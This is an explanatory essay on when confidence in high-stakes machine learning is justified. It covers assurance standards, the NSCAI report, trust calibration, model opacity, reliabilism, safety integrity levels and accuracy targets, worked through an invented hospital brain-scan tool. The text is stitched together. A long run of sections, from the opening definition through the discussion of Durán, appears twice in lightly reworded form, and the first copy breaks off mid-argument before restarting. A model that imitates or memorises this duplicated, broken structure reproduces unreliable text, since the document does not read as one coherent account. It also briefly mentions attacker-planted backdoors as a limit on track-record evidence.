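# Justified confidence in AI systems: deciding when high-stakes machine learning can be trusted, and how security vulnerabilities change the answer

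## What justified confidence in an AI system means

Someone has justified confidence in an AI system when they believe it will do what its makers claim and can support that belief with evidence and argument. Such confidence matters most in high-stakes uses, where a failure can kill or seriously harm people, or disable something they depend on. Long before machine learning, engineers developed methods for showing that control systems in aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signalling would behave as intended. Some of those methods do not work for machine learning, because developers train a model on data and cannot fully explain afterwards how it works. Security vulnerabilities make confidence even harder to justify, because an attacker looks for the failures that average test results hide.

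The brain-scan tool is an invented example, and all figures given for it are illustrative. A hospital sends each head scan to a model, which flags scans that appear to show bleeding. Flagged scans go to the front of the radiologist's queue. If the tool misses a bleed, the patient may wait for hours. Before the hospital starts using the tool, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to trust it.

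### Where the term comes from

"Justified confidence" is a term from systems engineering. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. People also use "assurance" for the work of producing those grounds.

On this definition, assurance is always about a claim, which the standard defines as a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty. For example, a vendor could claim that over the next twelve months, on adult scans from the hospital's two present scanners, its brain-scan tool's miss rate (the share of real bleeds it fails to flag) will stay below 5%, and state how sure it is. Saying only that the tool is safe would not qualify as a claim.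 The scanners, the patients and the period are part of the operating conditions, the range of circumstances for which the vendor makes the claim.

ISO/IEC/IEEE note that people generally want grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, especially if it is complex, new or uses a technology with a history of problems, such as software. The more heavily people depend on the system, the stronger those grounds must be. A hospital may need only fairly weak evidence for a tool that flags scans if a radiologist reads every scan within the hour anyway, but it needs far more if it sends patients home overnight because the tool did not flag them.

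Confidence also differs from performance. A tool that misses 2 bleeds out of 50 and a tool that misses 200 out of 5,000 both have a measured miss rate of 4%, but the larger test gives much stronger evidence that the true rate is close to 4%. The standard allows that work to reduce uncertainty can be worth doing even when the estimate does not change. It also separates confidence that the specification meets the real need from confidence that the finished system meets the specification. A tool specified to find fresh bleeds could pass every test and still be unsuitable for a ward whose patients often arrive a week after a fall.

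The standard defines terms but provides no method of measurement. The question of how much confidence is enough became prominent in 2021, when the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body set up by Congress, adopted the phrase "justified confidence" in its final report. In the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, which cites the 2019 edition of the standard, the commissioners asked officials, "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" They gave no number, but expected the people responsible for a system to weigh the risks, opportunities and trade-offs in each situation. They grouped their recommendations into five areas.

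For robust and reliable AI, they asked for more research on security and robustness, and for system designs that limit the consequences when a component fails. They also wanted sustained research on how people and machines work together. They judged the testing methods used for older systems insufficient and called for an entirely new type. The remaining two areas, leadership and accountability, cover the appointment of senior officials for responsible AI, as well as auditing, reporting and ways for staff to raise concerns. Much of this concerns the organisation around the model, which has to notice a failure and be able to act on it.

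NSCAI also conceded in a footnote that there is less science about why, when and how AI systems fail than there is for software or people. Heather Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave one reason at a September 2022 workshop for the US Army, recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). She argued that test designers rely on what they already know about a kind of system when they choose what to test. Radar has had some 80 years of small changes, performance tests and operator experience, while AI has very little of that.

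### Trust, trustworthiness and justified confidence

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, roughly whether it will do the job under its operating conditions. Either can exist without the other. Confidence is justified when it matches the system's trustworthiness and rests on good reasons. The reasons matter even when the conclusion is correct. A hospital that buys a sound tool because the brochure was attractive would have bought a bad tool just as readily. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* uses the example of a physician who believes that a sepsis prediction model is trustworthy and acts on its predictions to examine what would justify that belief.

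Writers use terms such as "trust" and "reliance" differently. In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi define trust as handing over a task with little or no control over how it is done. They reserve "reliance" for cases where someone keeps control, including the power to stop the system. They conclude that trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted, although organisations may still delegate tasks to it under supervision. Justified confidence, as used here, does not require giving up control, and can be based partly on supervision.

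*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a case of too much trust in an AI system. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and scored 0.954 for area under the ROC curve. Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time, but it is the chance that the network ranks a random face from the "criminal" set above a random face from the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. That drop is good evidence that the network had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but it is no evidence that faces reveal criminality. Wu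 and Zhang still went on to announce a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. As Durán argues, no degree of accuracy in sorting the photographs would justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial traits.

Trust can also be too low. Suppose a tool that flags possible bleeds on brain scans performs as its vendor claims. In its first week it flags three healthy scans, and the senior radiologist on duty stops looking at the flags. A month later, a flagged scan with a real bleed sits in her ordinary queue until the evening, which delays the patient's treatment. The vendor had said to expect a few false alarms a week, so the three she saw gave her no reason to trust the tool less.

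Raising trust is therefore a poor goal in itself. Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the same Army workshop about an experiment in which her group gave people a better view of the information behind an automated adviser's suggestions. The participants trusted the adviser less, but they got better at spotting its mistakes and did better at the task overall.

### How developers train and test a model

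Many image-recognition models are built through supervised learning. Developers pair each example with a known answer, called the label, and an algorithm finds a mapping from examples to labels (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). The brain-scan tool, for example, might be trained on 40,000 old scans that radiologists have labelled "bleeding" or "no bleeding". The model is a long calculation that turns the brightness values in a scan into a score between 0 and 1, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

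At first the weights are close to random, so the scores are useless. The training program runs a batch of scans through the calculation, measures how far the scores are from the labels, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then pick a threshold, say 0.3, and the tool flags any scan that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but also raises more false alarms.

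Good scores on the training scans prove little, because training fitted the model's weights to those scans. Developers therefore keep some labelled scans out of training and test on them afterwards. If the held-back set contains 500 bleeds and the tool misses 20, its miss rate on the test is 4%. Expecting the same rate in the hospital means assuming that future scans will resemble the held-back ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Models are often brittle, meaning they perform well within some range of conditions and poorly outside it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the underlying assumption as a hope that a system which works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, though nobody has defined "similar" for the model in advance.

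With conventional software, by contrast, a programmer could write a bleed detector by hand that flags any region inside the skull brighter than a set level and larger than a set volume. It would probably be a bad detector. But a radiologist could read the rule and object at once that calcium deposits are bright too, and that the program will miss old blood because it is darker than fresh blood. She needs no test data, because she can compare the rule with what she knows.

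In established safety engineering, reviewers check that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that any leftover code does no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call these checks intent, correctness and innocuity. They are hard to apply to a trained model. Reviewers can print out every weight, but they have no specification for what any particular weight should be. People still write much of the system, including the training code, the labelling instructions and the threshold, and reviewers can and should examine all of it. But nobody wrote the rule that separates bleeding from no bleeding, so reviewers cannot check it in this way.

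*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows two terms from Anders Søgaard for what experts cannot understand about a model. Training opacity means that they cannot tell, by inspecting the model, how the training data led to its weights. The learning process is so sensitive that even the order of the examples can change the result. Inference opacity means that they cannot tell why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* points out that regulation and education can reduce the problems caused by trade secrets and by users' lack of technical training. Training and inference opacity have different causes and would remain even if a vendor published everything.

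### Does justification require understanding?

Philosophers were already arguing about computations too long for anyone to check. *Grounds for trust* (2019) starts from a definition of epistemic opacity in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its elements that bear on knowledge. It then treats those elements as the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and survey every step. If justification consists of these steps, an opaque model leaves its users without a justification.

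One response, which Durán calls transparency, is to recover the steps or something close to them. His examples include LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to a complicated one near a single case. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

The other response is that nobody needs to know the steps. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge developed by Alvin Goldman among others, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. People with good eyesight who see a cup on the table are justified in believing it is there, even though most of them know nothing about the retina. Durán applies the theory to algorithms and calls this computational reliabilism. On his account, a person is justified in believing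 an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time.

The most familiar support for this view comes from medicine. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades because the evidence shows that it helps, although how it works is still not settled. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, quotes a 2023 paper by Bradshaw and colleagues arguing that neither trust nor transparency requires understanding how an intervention works. Other writers in the review hold that clinicians mainly need to be satisfied that a tool is accurate and reliable. Opponents ask how patients could entrust their lives to decisions when nobody can follow how they were reached.

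The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. A trial tests a fixed molecule in human bodies, which change slowly. But a software update to a scanner can suddenly change every image the brain-scan tool receives, and the vendor may later retrain the model. AI systems, unlike drugs, also face adversaries. Taddeo and colleagues argue that an AI system's past behaviour neither predicts how it will withstand future attacks nor shows that nobody has already corrupted it. Their example is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Until someone uses the trigger, a compromised model's record can look the same as a clean model's.

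Durán answers part of this by defining reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. A track record is only one sign of that propensity. He looks for further evidence in what he calls reliability indicators, which he sorts into the technical performance of the algorithm, the scientific practice around it, and the scrutiny of a competent community. People trust a microscope on similar grounds, since its design uses the laws of optics, trained observers use it, and other scientists can reject what they report. Durán can therefore call the face classifier unreliable despite its score, because no body of knowledge connects facial traits with crime.

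I find this a real improvement on "it has worked so far", but it moves the difficulty elsewhere.

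## What justified confidence in an AI system means

To have justified confidence in an AI system is to believe that it will do what its makers claim and to be able to support that belief with evidence and argument. This matters most in high-stakes uses, where a failure can kill or seriously harm people, or disable something they depend on. Long before machine learning, engineers working on aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signalling developed methods for showing that a control system would behave as intended. Some of those methods cannot be applied to machine learning, because developers train a model on data and cannot fully explain how it works. Attackers make confidence harder to justify, because they look for failures that don't show up in average test results.

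The brain-scan tool is an invented example, and all its figures are illustrative. A model checks each of a hospital's head scans and flags those that appear to show bleeding. Flagged scans go to the front of the radiologist's queue, so a patient whose bleed the tool misses may wait for hours. Before the hospital starts using the tool, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to trust it.

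### Where the term comes from

"Justified confidence" is a systems engineering term. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. People also use "assurance" for the work of producing those grounds.

Under this definition, assurance is always about a claim. The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty. "The brain-scan tool is safe" does not qualify. A better candidate would be that over the next twelve months, on adult scans from the hospital's two current scanners, the tool's miss rate (the share of real bleeds it fails to flag) stays below 5%, with a statement of how sure the vendor is. The scanners, patients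 and period are part of the operating conditions, the circumstances for which the vendor makes the claim.

ISO/IEC/IEEE note that people generally want such grounds before they depend on a system, especially one that is complex, new, or uses a technology with a history of problems, such as software. Heavier dependence requires stronger grounds. Fairly weak evidence for the tool may be enough if a radiologist reads every scan within the hour anyway, but the hospital needs far stronger evidence if it sends patients home overnight because the tool did not flag them.

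Confidence also differs from performance. A tool that misses 2 bleeds out of 50 and a tool that misses 200 out of 5,000 have the same measured miss rate, 4%, but the larger test gives a much more precise estimate of the true rate. Under the standard, work that reduces uncertainty can be worthwhile even when the estimate does not change. The standard also separates confidence that the specification meets the real need from confidence that the finished system meets the specification. A tool whose specification covers only fresh bleeds could pass every test and still fail on a ward where patients often arrive a week after a fall.

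The standard defines terms but leaves measurement to others. The question of how much confidence is needed became prominent in 2021, when the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body set up by Congress, adopted the phrase "justified confidence" in its final report. In the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, which cites the 2019 edition of the standard, the commissioners asked officials "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" They gave no number. They expected the people responsible for a system to weigh the risks, opportunities and trade-offs in each case, and they grouped their recommendations into five areas.

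To make AI robust and reliable, they asked for more research on security and robustness, and for system designs that limit the consequences when a component fails. They also wanted sustained research on how people and machines work together. They judged the testing methods for older systems insufficient and called for an entirely new type of testing. Their recommendations on leadership cover appointing senior officials for responsible AI, and those on accountability cover auditing, reporting and ways for staff to raise concerns. Much of this concerns the organisation around the model, which has to notice a failure and be able to act on it.

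NSCAI also conceded in a footnote that there is less science about the limits of AI systems, including why, when and how they fail, than about the limits of software or people. Heather Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave one reason at a September 2022 workshop on the US Army's use of AI. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) records Frase's argument that test designers rely on what they already know about a kind of system to test it efficiently. AI has very little of the history that radar has built up over some 80 years of small changes, performance tests and operator experience.

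### Trust, trustworthiness and justified confidence

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, roughly whether it will do its job under its operating conditions. Either can exist without the other. Justified confidence is an attitude that matches the system's trustworthiness, and does so for good reasons. The reasons matter even when the conclusion is correct, because a hospital that buys a sound tool on the strength of an attractive brochure would have bought a bad one just as readily. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* uses the example of a physician who believes that a sepsis-prediction model is trustworthy, and acts on that belief, to raise the question of what would justify it.

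Writers use these terms differently. In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi define trust as handing over a task while keeping little or no control over how it is done. They use "reliance" for cases where someone keeps control, including the power to stop the system. They conclude that trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted, although organisations may still delegate tasks to it under supervision. Justified confidence does not require giving up control, since supervision can be one of the reasons for being confident in a system.

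*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a case in which trust was too high. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means it had about a 95% chance of ranking a random face from the "criminal" group above a random face from the other group. (Durán reads the figure as being right about 95% of the time.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. That check is good evidence that the network had picked up some real difference between the two groups of photographs, but it is no evidence that faces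 reveal criminality. Wu and Zhang nevertheless announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. As Durán argues, no degree of accuracy in sorting the photographs would justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial traits.

Trust can also be too low. Suppose the brain-scan tool performs as claimed, but in its first week it flags three healthy scans while a senior radiologist is on duty, and she stops looking at the flags. A month later, a flagged scan with a real bleed sits in her ordinary queue until the evening, and the delay harms the patient. The vendor had said to expect a few false alarms a week, so the three she saw were no reason to trust the tool less.

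Raising trust is a poor goal in itself. At the Army workshop recorded by the National Academies, Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology described an experiment in which her group gave people a better view of the information behind an automated adviser's suggestions. The participants trusted the adviser's capabilities less, but they were better at telling when it was wrong and did better at the task overall.

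### How developers train and test a model

Many image-recognition models are built by supervised learning, in which developers pair each example with a known answer, called the label, and an algorithm finds a mapping from examples to labels (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). For the brain-scan tool, the examples might be 40,000 old scans that radiologists have labelled "bleeding" or "no bleeding". The model is a long calculation that turns the brightness values in a scan into a score between 0 and 1. It contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

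At the start, the weights are close to random, so the scores are useless. The training program runs a batch of scans through the calculation, measures how far the scores are from the labels, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then pick a threshold, say 0.3, and the tool flags any scan that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but also raises more false alarms.

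Good scores on the training scans prove little, because training fitted the weights to those scans. Developers therefore keep some labelled scans out of training and test the tool on them afterwards. If the held-back set contains 500 bleeds and the tool misses 20, its miss rate on the test is 4%. Applying that figure to the hospital assumes that future scans resemble the held-back ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used in training and testing and the data the tool receives in use. Models are often brittle, meaning that they perform well within some range of conditions and poorly outside it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the underlying assumption as a hope that a system which works on its training examples will work on all similar ones. That hope depends heavily on what counts as "similar", which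 nobody has defined for the model in advance.

Conventional software is different because an expert can read its rules and compare them with what she knows. For example, a programmer could write a bleed detector by hand that flags any region inside the skull brighter than a set level and larger than a set volume. It would probably be a bad detector, but a radiologist could see its faults from the rule, without test data. Calcium deposits are also bright, so the program would flag them by mistake, and old blood is darker than fresh blood, so the program would miss it.

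In established safety engineering, reviewers systematically check that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that any leftover code does no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call these three tasks intent, correctness and innocuity. They are hard to apply to a trained model, because reviewers can print out every weight but have no specification for what any particular weight should be. People still write much of the system, including the training code, the labelling instructions and the threshold, and reviewers can and should examine all of it. But they cannot review the rule that separates bleeding from no bleeding, because nobody wrote it.

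*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's terms for two kinds of opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell, by inspecting the model, how the training data led to its weights. The learning process is so sensitive that even the order of the examples can change the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot tell why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. Regulation and education can reduce the opacity that comes from trade secrets and users' lack of technical training, as *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* points out. Training and inference opacity have different causes and would remain even if a vendor published everything about its model.

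### Does justification require understanding?

Philosophers were already arguing about computations too long for anyone to check. *Grounds for trust* (2019) starts from a definition on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that bear on knowledge. It then treats those elements as the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and survey every step. If justification consists of surveying the steps, then users of an opaque model have no justification.

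One response, which Durán calls transparency, is to recover the steps or something close to them. His examples include LIME, a technique that fits a simple, readable model to a complicated one's behaviour near a single case. When a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The other response is to deny that anyone needs the steps. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman and others developed, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. People with good eyesight who see a cup on the table are justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about the retina. Durán's computational reliabilism applies the theory to algorithms. It holds that a person is justified in believing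 an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time.

The most familiar support for this view comes from medicine, where psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades because the evidence shows that it helps, even though how it works remains unsettled. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, quotes Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), who argue that neither trust nor transparency requires understanding an intervention's mechanism. Other writers cited in the review hold that clinicians mainly need to be satisfied that a tool is accurate and reliable. Opponents ask how patients could entrust their lives to decisions when nobody can follow how they were made.

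The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug trial tests a fixed molecule in human bodies, which change slowly. But a software update to a scanner can suddenly change every image the brain-scan tool receives, and the vendor may later retrain the model. AI systems, unlike drugs, also face attackers. Taddeo and colleagues argue that an AI system's past behaviour neither predicts how it will withstand future attacks nor shows that nobody has already corrupted it. Their example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Until someone uses the trigger, a compromised model's record can look the same as a clean one's.

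Durán answers part of this by defining reliability as more than a track record. It is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, if and when they occur. His indicators of reliability fall into three groups: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social process by which a community comes to accept its results. People trust a microscope on similar grounds, because its design draws on the laws of optics, trained observers use it, and other scientists can reject what they report. On this account, Durán can call the face classifier unreliable despite its score.

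That is a better position than "it has worked so far", but someone must still decide which range of cases is appropriate and show that the indicators really go with the propensity. Durán sets aside the question of how an indicator confers reliability. "Most of the time" is also a weak standard where a rare error kills. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors and misclassifications so long as the algorithm is reliable overall, but an attacker may need only an occasional error. Averages can also hide failures that affect whole groups of people. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania told the Army workshop that a method whose range of answers includes the right one for 95% of people might not include it for anyone in a group that makes up less than 5% of the population.

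Bloomfield and Rushby start from a much more demanding standard. They describe established practice as requiring near-complete understanding of how a critical system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Part of their reason is that testing alone would take far too long to establish the failure rates that aviation demands. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%. With strong prior reasons to think the system has no faults, the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n hours without failure.

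Learned models cannot meet this standard, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept. Explanation techniques do not solve the problem. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that methods such as LIME do not by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes, and that they may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Durán adds that an account of the functions that produced an output cannot, without circularity, also be the reason for believing the output. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore seek understanding elsewhere. They rely as little as possible on the model and surround it with guards, which are separate and usually simpler components that check or limit what the model can cause. Guards are not a complete solution either, because a guard for a self-driving car must itself recognise other vehicles, which again takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude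 that engineers need both guards and direct evidence about the model.

The evidence a hospital needs for its brain-scan tool depends on the claim it wants to rely on. If the tool has worked well on similar patients and the same scanners, and checks show that those conditions still hold, the hospital can justifiably be confident that the tool will usually move scans that show bleeds up the queue. That record cannot justify confidence that the tool will work on a new scanner or is safe from a supplier with a motive to tamper, even with more scans of the same kind. For those claims, the hospital needs evidence from tests on the new scanner and from deliberate attacks, or a workflow in which little harm results when the tool fails to flag a bleed.

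## Stating what the system must do and how often it may fail

Before anyone can gather evidence about a system, someone has to decide what the evidence must show. A testable claim specifies the version of the system, its use, its operating conditions, the harm people want to avoid, and how often they will tolerate it.

The version includes the decision threshold as well as the weights, because changing either can change the miss rate. The use matters because the same mistake can be harmless in one workflow and fatal in another.

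Operating conditions can greatly change a system's score. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes tests from 2024 in which researchers at Arizona State University gave block-stacking puzzles to o1-preview, an OpenAI language model. It solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles but only 23.63% of those that needed at least 20 steps. A vendor could have truthfully claimed 97.8% and still misled any customer with long puzzles.

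The last two parts of the claim concern risk. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level society accepts in a given context, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level. People may tolerate more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any airline passenger would today. The tolerable level is a judgement about how much harm people should accept, so test data cannot determine it. The Academies expect engineers, companies, regulators and the public to work it out together.

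### Two uses of the brain-scan tool

The hospital could use the brain-scan tool in two ways, and all the figures here are illustrative. The hospital takes 10,000 head scans a year, of which 300 show a bleed. In Use A, the tool only moves suspected bleeds up the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan. With a miss rate of 5%, the tool misses 15 of the 300 bleeds, and those patients wait their ordinary turn. If one in 50 of these delays causes harm, the misses harm an average of 0.3 patients a year, or about one every three years.

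In Use B, the tool clears every scan it does not flag, and nobody reads the cleared scans. If every miss then does harm, the tool can miss only 0.3 of the 300 bleeds on average to stay at 0.3 harms a year, a miss rate of 0.1%. The model, scanners and patients are the same as in Use A, but the miss rate has to be 50 times lower.

| Part of the claim | Use A | Use B |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 2.1, threshold 0.3 | Release 2.1, threshold 0.3 |
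| Use | Reorders the queue; a radiologist reads every scan | Clears unflagged scans, which nobody reads |
| Operating conditions | Adult scans from the two current scanners, for 12 months | Adult scans from the two current scanners, for 12 months |
| Harm | Injury because treatment came late | Injury because nobody found the bleed |
| Tolerable rate of harm | 0.3 a year | 0.3 a year |
| Highest miss rate this allows | 5% | 0.1% |

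The case for Use A depends as much on the figure of one harmful delay in 50 as on the miss rate. If one delay in 10 did harm, the tool could miss only 1% of bleeds. The share of delays that do harm depends on how quickly radiologists get through the ordinary queue, so a staff shortage could raise the rate of harm even if the model did not change. The hospital should therefore include a maximum waiting time in the operating conditions and check that waits stay within it.

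The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because a tool that flagged all 10,000 scans would miss nothing but be useless in either workflow.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in several industries sort systems into safety integrity levels. The worse the consequences of a failure, the higher the level, and the more redundancy, testing and design discipline the system needs. In the general industrial standard IEC 61508, the levels run from 1 to 4, the highest. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction might need level 1, while an aircraft's electronic flight controls would need level 4.

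*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the safety levels used in different industries and gives the approximate failure rate for each. The strictest level is A in aviation and D in the car industry.

| Failures per hour | Aviation | Cars | General industry (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | – | – |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | – | D | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | B | B and C | 3 |
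| 1 in 1,000,000 | – | A | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | C | – | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | D | – | – |

Aviation also has a level E, for systems that may fail more often than once in 1,000 hours. For equipment that people use only occasionally, IEC 61508 has a second scale, which runs from one failure in 10 uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4. If each scan with a bleed counts as one use of the brain-scan tool, a 5% miss rate falls within level 1, and a 0.1% miss rate reaches level 3.

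Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aviation's strictest figure comes from this requirement. For a modern type, that life is between 100 million and a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes each, so one failure in all that time is roughly one per billion hours.

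The rates in the table are only a rough guide, as Lohn acknowledges. The aviation software standard DO-178C warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of software errors the way engineers do for random hardware failures. Hardware parts wear out or break at some average rate, but a programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. For software, the aviation levels therefore set how rigorous the development process must be. The car standard, ISO 26262, does not set precise failure probabilities either, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, so a car maker that meets level D has not shown that its system fails less than once in 100 million hours.

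Car engineers choose a level by rating each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E1, for the least likely situations, to E4, for the most likely. Controllability runs from C1, where a driver can easily prevent the harm, to C3, where the driver can do little or nothing. In the grid that Lohn reproduces, the sum of the three numbers determines the level. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with lower totals get no level.

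Lohn gives inadvertent airbag deployment as an example of level D and the loss of both rear lights as an example of level A. Automation can raise the level of a hazard even when nothing else changes. If a fault could kill (S3) and occurs in a situation that drivers meet all the time (E4), but a driver can easily correct it (C1), the total is 8 and the level is B. In a car with nobody at the wheel, controllability becomes C3, which raises the total for the same fault to 10 and the level to D.

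### From failures per hour to accuracy per image

Lohn used these levels to calculate how accurate an image classifier would have to be. At ten images a second, a system processes 36 million images in 1,000 hours. Aviation's level D allows one failure in that time. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, the classifier needs an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The lowest car level is a thousand times stricter.

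When Lohn wrote in September 2020, the best classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, found the right label somewhat under 90% of the time with one guess and somewhat over 95% of the time with five. Those figures are now out of date. In 2025 the National Academies gave 97.0% for what they called today's best algorithm, but they cited a 2019 paper, and the figure fits Lohn's range for five guesses rather than one. Carchidi, writing in March 2026, accepts that AI models' benchmark scores keep rising but argues that higher scores have not brought guarantees of performance.

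Lohn's argument does not depend much on the exact score. At ten images a second, even a classifier with 99.9% accuracy would make a mistake every 100 seconds on average. Its error rate would have to fall by a factor of 36,000 to reach aviation's level D.

The argument depends far more on treating every error on a single image as a failure of the whole system. A self-driving car that fails to detect a stopped vehicle in one image can detect it in the next, a tenth of a second later. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car's tracking software remembers objects between images, so it loses the vehicle ahead only after nine misses in a row, and the car crashes only after five more. At Lohn's ten images a second, the detector would have to fail continuously for 1.4 seconds to cause a crash.

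The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle, varying how often the car detected that vehicle and how long the gaps between detections lasted. More frequent detection prevented more collisions until the detection rate reached about 75%, after which further improvement made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and a car with a fairly low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

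Many errors are also harmless, such as when a detector misses a distant car. According to the highway-driving model in *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), only 19.9% of severe perception errors can cause the vehicle to fail. This makes the detector's allowable rate of severe errors about five times higher, which closes only a small part of the gap that Lohn found. The rest of the improvement has to come from combining several images or from other safeguards.

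In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) criticise developers and researchers for not connecting the accuracy of a component to the safety of the whole system. They take two sample claims from an earlier template for arguing that a self-driving car is safe. One is that the car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The other is that its object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't connect the two figures. To do so, Salay and colleagues list the traffic situations in which a wrong move would cause a crash, then work out which sequences of errors would produce that move. When a car is waiting to turn left, for example, the dangerous sequence makes the road look clear long enough for the car to pull out in front of oncoming traffic. Developers then estimate how often the situation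 and the sequence occur together.

### A worked example from aviation

Pai (2025) does this kind of calculation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A failed warning is a minor hazard because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so Pai starts from the rate in Lohn's example, one failure in 1,000 flight hours. Pai then divides that allowance among the parts of the system, which leaves the sign detector able to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

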